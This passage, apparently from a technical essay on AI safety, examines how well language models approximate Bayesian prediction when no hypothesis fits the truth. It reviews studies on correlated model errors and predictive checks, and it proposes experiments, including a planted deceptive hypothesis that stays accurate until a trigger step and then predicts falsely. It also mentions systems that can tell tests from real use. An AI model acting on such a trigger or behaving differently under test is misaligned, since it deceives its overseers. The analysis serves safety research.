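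Here $Z_{1:n}$ are the observations so far. Suppose a model is given 50 coin tosses and then generates more. If the model is Bayesian, its prediction for the hundredth generated toss, averaged over many continuations, should equal its prediction for the first, because data sampled from its own predictions doesn't change those predictions on average.

With 25 invented tosses, most of the models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100, failures were more common. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would.

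Falck and colleagues knew the true source, and the Bayesian model they used for comparison included it among its hypotheses. But the test doesn't use that source. A learner whose only hypotheses give heads probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 passes perfectly, even if the coin is fair. Passing is therefore evidence of Bayesian updating, not of realizability. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to make language models satisfy the property being tested. The method improved their calibration on question-answering benchmarks without making them less accurate.

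Newer models do better at Bayesian updating when they can reason first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a fictional laboratory task in which they had to identify a protein as one of eight types from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt contained the prior and every probability needed to compute the posterior, so the true type was among the hypotheses by design. When models had to answer immediately, the final probability they gave the correct type was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian's. When they could write out their reasoning first, three recent models came close to the exact posterior. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but matched the exact Bayesian's performance when it could.

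The models were less consistent between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related events, such as a film being rated at least 90 per cent and at least 95 per cent. For almost every model and rule of probability tested, more than half the sets of answers broke the rule when each question was asked in a separate conversation. When the questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini's answers broke the rules in 10 per cent of cases and those of Gemma, a smaller open model, in one case out of 30. A guardrail that starts a new conversation for each action would therefore need to store its beliefs outside the conversation, as Filbry and colleagues recommend.

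Other studies find that models become more Bayesian as they improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports this for larger models in five families that had only been pretrained. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a purpose-built network trained on task families that included the true one generally came closer to the exact Bayesian predictor with more training prompts and longer contexts. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) used real datasets, for which nobody knows the truth. Its network's posteriors were about as good as those of standard methods, but all of them would share any error in the statistical model.

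### What a trained network does when the truth is missing

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested a case in which the true source was outside the hypothesis family. They trained small transformers on random sequences from a known family and compared them with the exact Bayesian predictor for that family. In one family, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values, and each value depends only on the previous value of the same kind. The test sequences came from the same kind of source, but with the 64 labels shuffled. Both predictors therefore matched each symbol to the wrong pair, and no hypothesis in the family fit the sequences.

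The exact predictor's error should settle at

$$h(a_{t+1} \mid a_t) + h(b_{t+1} \mid b_t) - h(a_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid a_t, b_t)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two values as the predictors read them at step $t$, and $h$ is the average uncertainty that remains about the next values. This is the information lost by treating the two values as independent. For one group of sources, the formula gives 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's error was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309, or 1.6 nats. At that rate, it takes only 43 symbols to accumulate 69 nats, the total error allowed for a truth with prior weight $2^{-100}$.

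Making the transformer larger brought its error closer to the exact predictor's early in the sequence, but a larger size can't remove the error that the exact predictor also makes. This is good evidence that a network can inherit the limits of the hypotheses it learned from, and that a longer prompt doesn't remove those limits.

In a related test, the source changed partway through the sequence, so each half fitted the training family but the whole did not. At 768 symbols after the change, the transformer's extra error was still 0.35 bits per symbol, almost exactly what the Bayesian calculation predicted.

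Training can also fail to find the truth even when the class contains it. In another family, the pairing of values with symbols was hidden and differed between sequences. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's error was 0.038 bits, while two-layer transformers had errors of 0.143 and 0.134. This supports Hubinger's distinction between what a class contains and what training finds, though eight-layer transformers with more training almost closed the gap, with errors of about 0.040.

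Feder and Urbanke's largest network had 26 million parameters, and they caution that matching the loss of a Bayesian predictor doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior. Language models also train on a far more varied mixture of sources, so shuffled labels may be a more severe change than most of those they will encounter.

### Whether different models make the same errors

Safety proposals that rely on disagreement between models need those models to make different errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This is more common among models that share a developer or architecture, and among more accurate models. As models improve, the errors that remain may therefore be ones that comparing their answers can't catch.

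*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the typical error by only 8 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32 per cent at a correlation of 0.2. However, a high correlation can arise without shared ignorance, since two ideal forecasters who both gave an event a 70 per cent chance would have identical errors whatever happened.

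Patterns in the errors can also have trivial causes. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points to shared random seeds, shared prompts and a preference for certain answer letters. One model chose "A" in 81 per cent of its replies. An experimenter should therefore shuffle the options and vary the prompts before taking agreement as evidence of shared knowledge, or disagreement as evidence against it.

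Disagreement between models still catches some errors that a single model's confidence misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that differences in meaning between the answers of a few similar-sized models reliably identify confident but wrong answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a second model assigns a low probability to the first model's answer. This method can also pass doubtful questions to a stronger model. Both methods can work even if the models' errors are strongly correlated, because only some errors need to differ. If two models share 60 of every 100 errors, comparing them can catch at most the other 40.

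None of these studies of real questions establishes whether the truth was in a model's class, because nobody knows what the class is. A guardrail also needs disagreement to rise when conditions change. In a survey of earlier work, Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 imitator by Menda and others that handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed enough. It was more robust, but in environments that restart after failure. The shuffled-label test suggests a harder case, in which separately trained networks all approximate the same misspecified Bayesian and would probably agree with one another while making a large error.

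### What predictive checks can reveal

Statisticians often look for misspecification with a predictive check. They simulate data from the fitted model and see whether some feature of the real data, such as an average or the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses, would be unusual in the simulations. The check can reveal a problem only in the features it compares. If heads and tails alternate, a fair-coin model will pass a check on the share of heads but fail one on the longest run within a few dozen tosses.

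Small errors that occur at every step are fairly easy to detect. Suppose a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 47.8 per cent, a gap of 0.001 nats. About 5,400 tosses are enough to tell the model's probability from the true one with a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. The same test is harder for a large language model because there are many features to check and the true probabilities are unknown.

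The number of random samples needed to find a rare context is inversely proportional to how often it occurs, however bad the error there. In the earlier example, an action causes harm half the time in a one-in-a-million context. A tester needs about three million random samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that context at all, and about six million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an accident. Until then, every check based on averages can look excellent.

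If the designer knows what the context looks like, she can create it deliberately, and a few dozen trials may be enough. This doesn't help with a context that nobody has thought of, or with a system that can tell tests from real use.

An imitator that has stopped asking the demonstrator also stops collecting answers to check its predictions against. The designer could keep asking the demonstrator at a random 1 per cent of steps. For the imitator that settled on a probability of 1/4 for heads when the coin was fair, about 38 answers would expose the error, and collecting them would take about 3,800 steps. At the same rate, it would take about 300 million steps to have a 95 per cent chance of checking the one-in-a-million context at least once.

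### Moving the travel agent out of the class

In the travel-agency simulation, the hypotheses give the employee a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 of saying yes to each question. An experimenter could easily adapt it by starting the employee's real probability for one client and one question at 1/3 and raising it towards 1/2, changing the client's preference to match. Each yes doubles the odds of the 2/3 hypothesis over the 1/3 hypothesis, and each no halves them.

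The table gives predictions from the imitator's rules, assuming it has already settled every other question. The plausibility threshold α is $10^{-8}$, so if the class contains the truth, the imitator has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of excluding it.

| Employee's real probability of yes | Gap from the closest hypothesis, in nats | Average queries before a hypothesis drops out | Chance of settling on the worse hypothesis, or on either in a tie |
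|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (in the class) | 0 | 81 | Less than one in 100 million |
| 0.40 | 0.010 | 135 | 0.002% |
| 0.45 | 0.029 | 268 | 0.4% |
| 0.48 | 0.046 | 536 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.059 | 729 | 50% for each |

The original α of $10^{-14}$ would hide part of the effect, because at 0.50 lock-in would take about 2,200 queries on average, or 26,500 of the run's 32,768 steps, and some runs would end before it happened. The rule for losing clients also needs to change. In the original, a client judges all the recommendations he has received. With α at $10^{-8}$, he would get about 2,200 good recommendations before the imitator locks in, and would need about 2,400 more recommendations to notice the change. The experimenter could have clients judge only their last 200 recommendations, and could count how many quit by chance in a control run where the employee makes every choice.

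A second version would test whether it matters where the error occurs. Suppose a client wants a Michelin star with probability 2/3 on most nights but insists on one for his anniversaries, which make up one request in 1,000. The employee knows the dates, but no hypothesis depends on them. The average gap is 0.0004 nats. The imitator settles on 2/3 and omits the star on a third of anniversaries, which loses this client in more than nine runs out of ten. The gap in the tie was about 145 times as large, but the imitator would lose clients far more slowly there.

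If queries tapered off and lost clients rose only gradually with the gap, including in runs where all 12 questions were misspecified, that would support the view that large models are close enough. Heavy losses at tiny gaps, which a lower α did little to reduce, would support the view that misspecification is central. The arithmetic already predicts such losses for the anniversary version, so the open question is how often real people behave like the client in that version.

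To test the third view, the experimenter would keep the employee's policy in the class and replace the exact posterior with one trained network, then with several. If this replacement lost more clients than removing her policy did, training would be a bigger weakness than non-realizability.

### Predicting an overseer who may react

The next experiment would train predictors of an overseer that is itself a language model and that approves or rejects requests. The experimenter can read the overseer's exact probabilities, so she can measure the gap per step directly, without estimating a floor. The floor was the main uncertainty in the loss figures for language models.

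The experiment would vary the predictor's size from a thousandth of the overseer's to ten times the overseer's. If the gap shrinks as a power of the predictor's size with an exponent of 0.25, which is within the range Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found, a thousandfold increase in size should reduce the gap by a factor of 5.6. If the gap levels off earlier, that would suggest a limit that a larger predictor can't remove.

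An experimenter could also vary how strongly the overseer reacts to a forecast of her approval. Suppose the chance of approval is 50 per cent when the forecast is 50 per cent, and falls by $s$ percentage points for each point the forecast rises. With $s$ at 0.8, a forecast of 51 per cent makes the true chance 49.2 per cent, a KL divergence of about 0.0006 nats. With $s$ at 20, the same forecast makes the true chance 30 per cent, and the divergence is 0.09 nats. A forecast of 50 per cent is correct in both cases, but a small error leads to a much larger divergence when the overseer reacts sharply. If the overseer reverses her decision abruptly at 50 per cent, there may be no correct forecast.

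For each combination, the experimenter would train ten predictors from different starting points and query the overseer at the 1 per cent of steps where they disagree most. If disagreement were unrelated to error, this would catch about 1 per cent of the largest errors. She could also train another system to search for requests that the predictors get wrong, a danger that Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems.

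If the gap kept shrinking towards zero even with larger, reactive overseers, and disagreement among the predictors revealed most of the large errors, the optimistic view would be much stronger. If the gap levelled off as soon as the overseer became larger or began to react, and the predictors all made the same errors, misspecification would be the main problem.

The easiest condition also tests the training process. If the overseer has the same architecture as the predictor, is no larger and ignores the forecast, then the predictor's class contains the truth by construction. A large gap that remained after long training would mean that training had failed to find the truth.

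### A planted hypothesis with a known trigger

The remaining experiment would measure how much influence a deceptive hypothesis gains as the honest one gets less accurate. The experimenter builds a mixture of two hypotheses about a stream of yes-or-no answers. The deceptive hypothesis is exactly right until a chosen trigger step, when it makes one false prediction with certainty. The honest hypothesis, which starts with 99.9 per cent of the weight, is slightly wrong at earlier steps but right at the trigger step.

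If the honest gap is $g$ nats per step, the deceptive hypothesis's odds in a typical run have grown by a factor of $e^{gn}$ when the trigger occurs at step $n$. The table gives the probability that the mixture then assigns to the false outcome.

| Honest gap per step, in nats | Trigger at step 1,000 | Trigger at step 10,000 | Trigger at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 96% |
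| 0.001 | 0.3% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The experimenter needs many runs because individual runs vary widely. With a gap of 0.001 and a trigger at step 10,000, the honest hypothesis is still ahead in about a quarter of them.

The experimenter would compare these results with the bound on the mixture's total error, which is $gn + \ln(1/w)$ for an honest hypothesis of prior weight $w$. In this example, the total error equals the bound once the trigger has eliminated the deceptive hypothesis. With a gap of 0.01 and a trigger at step 10,000, the total is 100 nats, about 93 of them from the single false prediction. The bound can therefore be tight, but it doesn't specify how much of the error comes from the critical prediction at the trigger.

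For an exact mixture, all this follows from Bayes' rule. The experiment becomes informative when a trained network replaces the mixture. The experimenter would train the network on many sequences, 99.9 per cent from the honest hypothesis and 0.1 per cent from the deceptive one, and then test it on sequences from the real source. She would also give the deceptive hypothesis errors of its own, since a real deceptive hypothesis would probably have some.

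If realistic honest hypotheses fitted as well as deceptive ones, the network's probability for the false outcome should stay near 0.1 per cent, as the optimistic view predicts. If it rose with the honest gap as in the table, the absence of the true hypothesis would explain the deceptive hypothesis's influence. If it was far above 0.1 per cent even with no honest gap, the cause would be the training process. The experimenter could then test Hubinger's explanation by making the deceptive pattern easier or harder to learn while keeping its share of the training data fixed.
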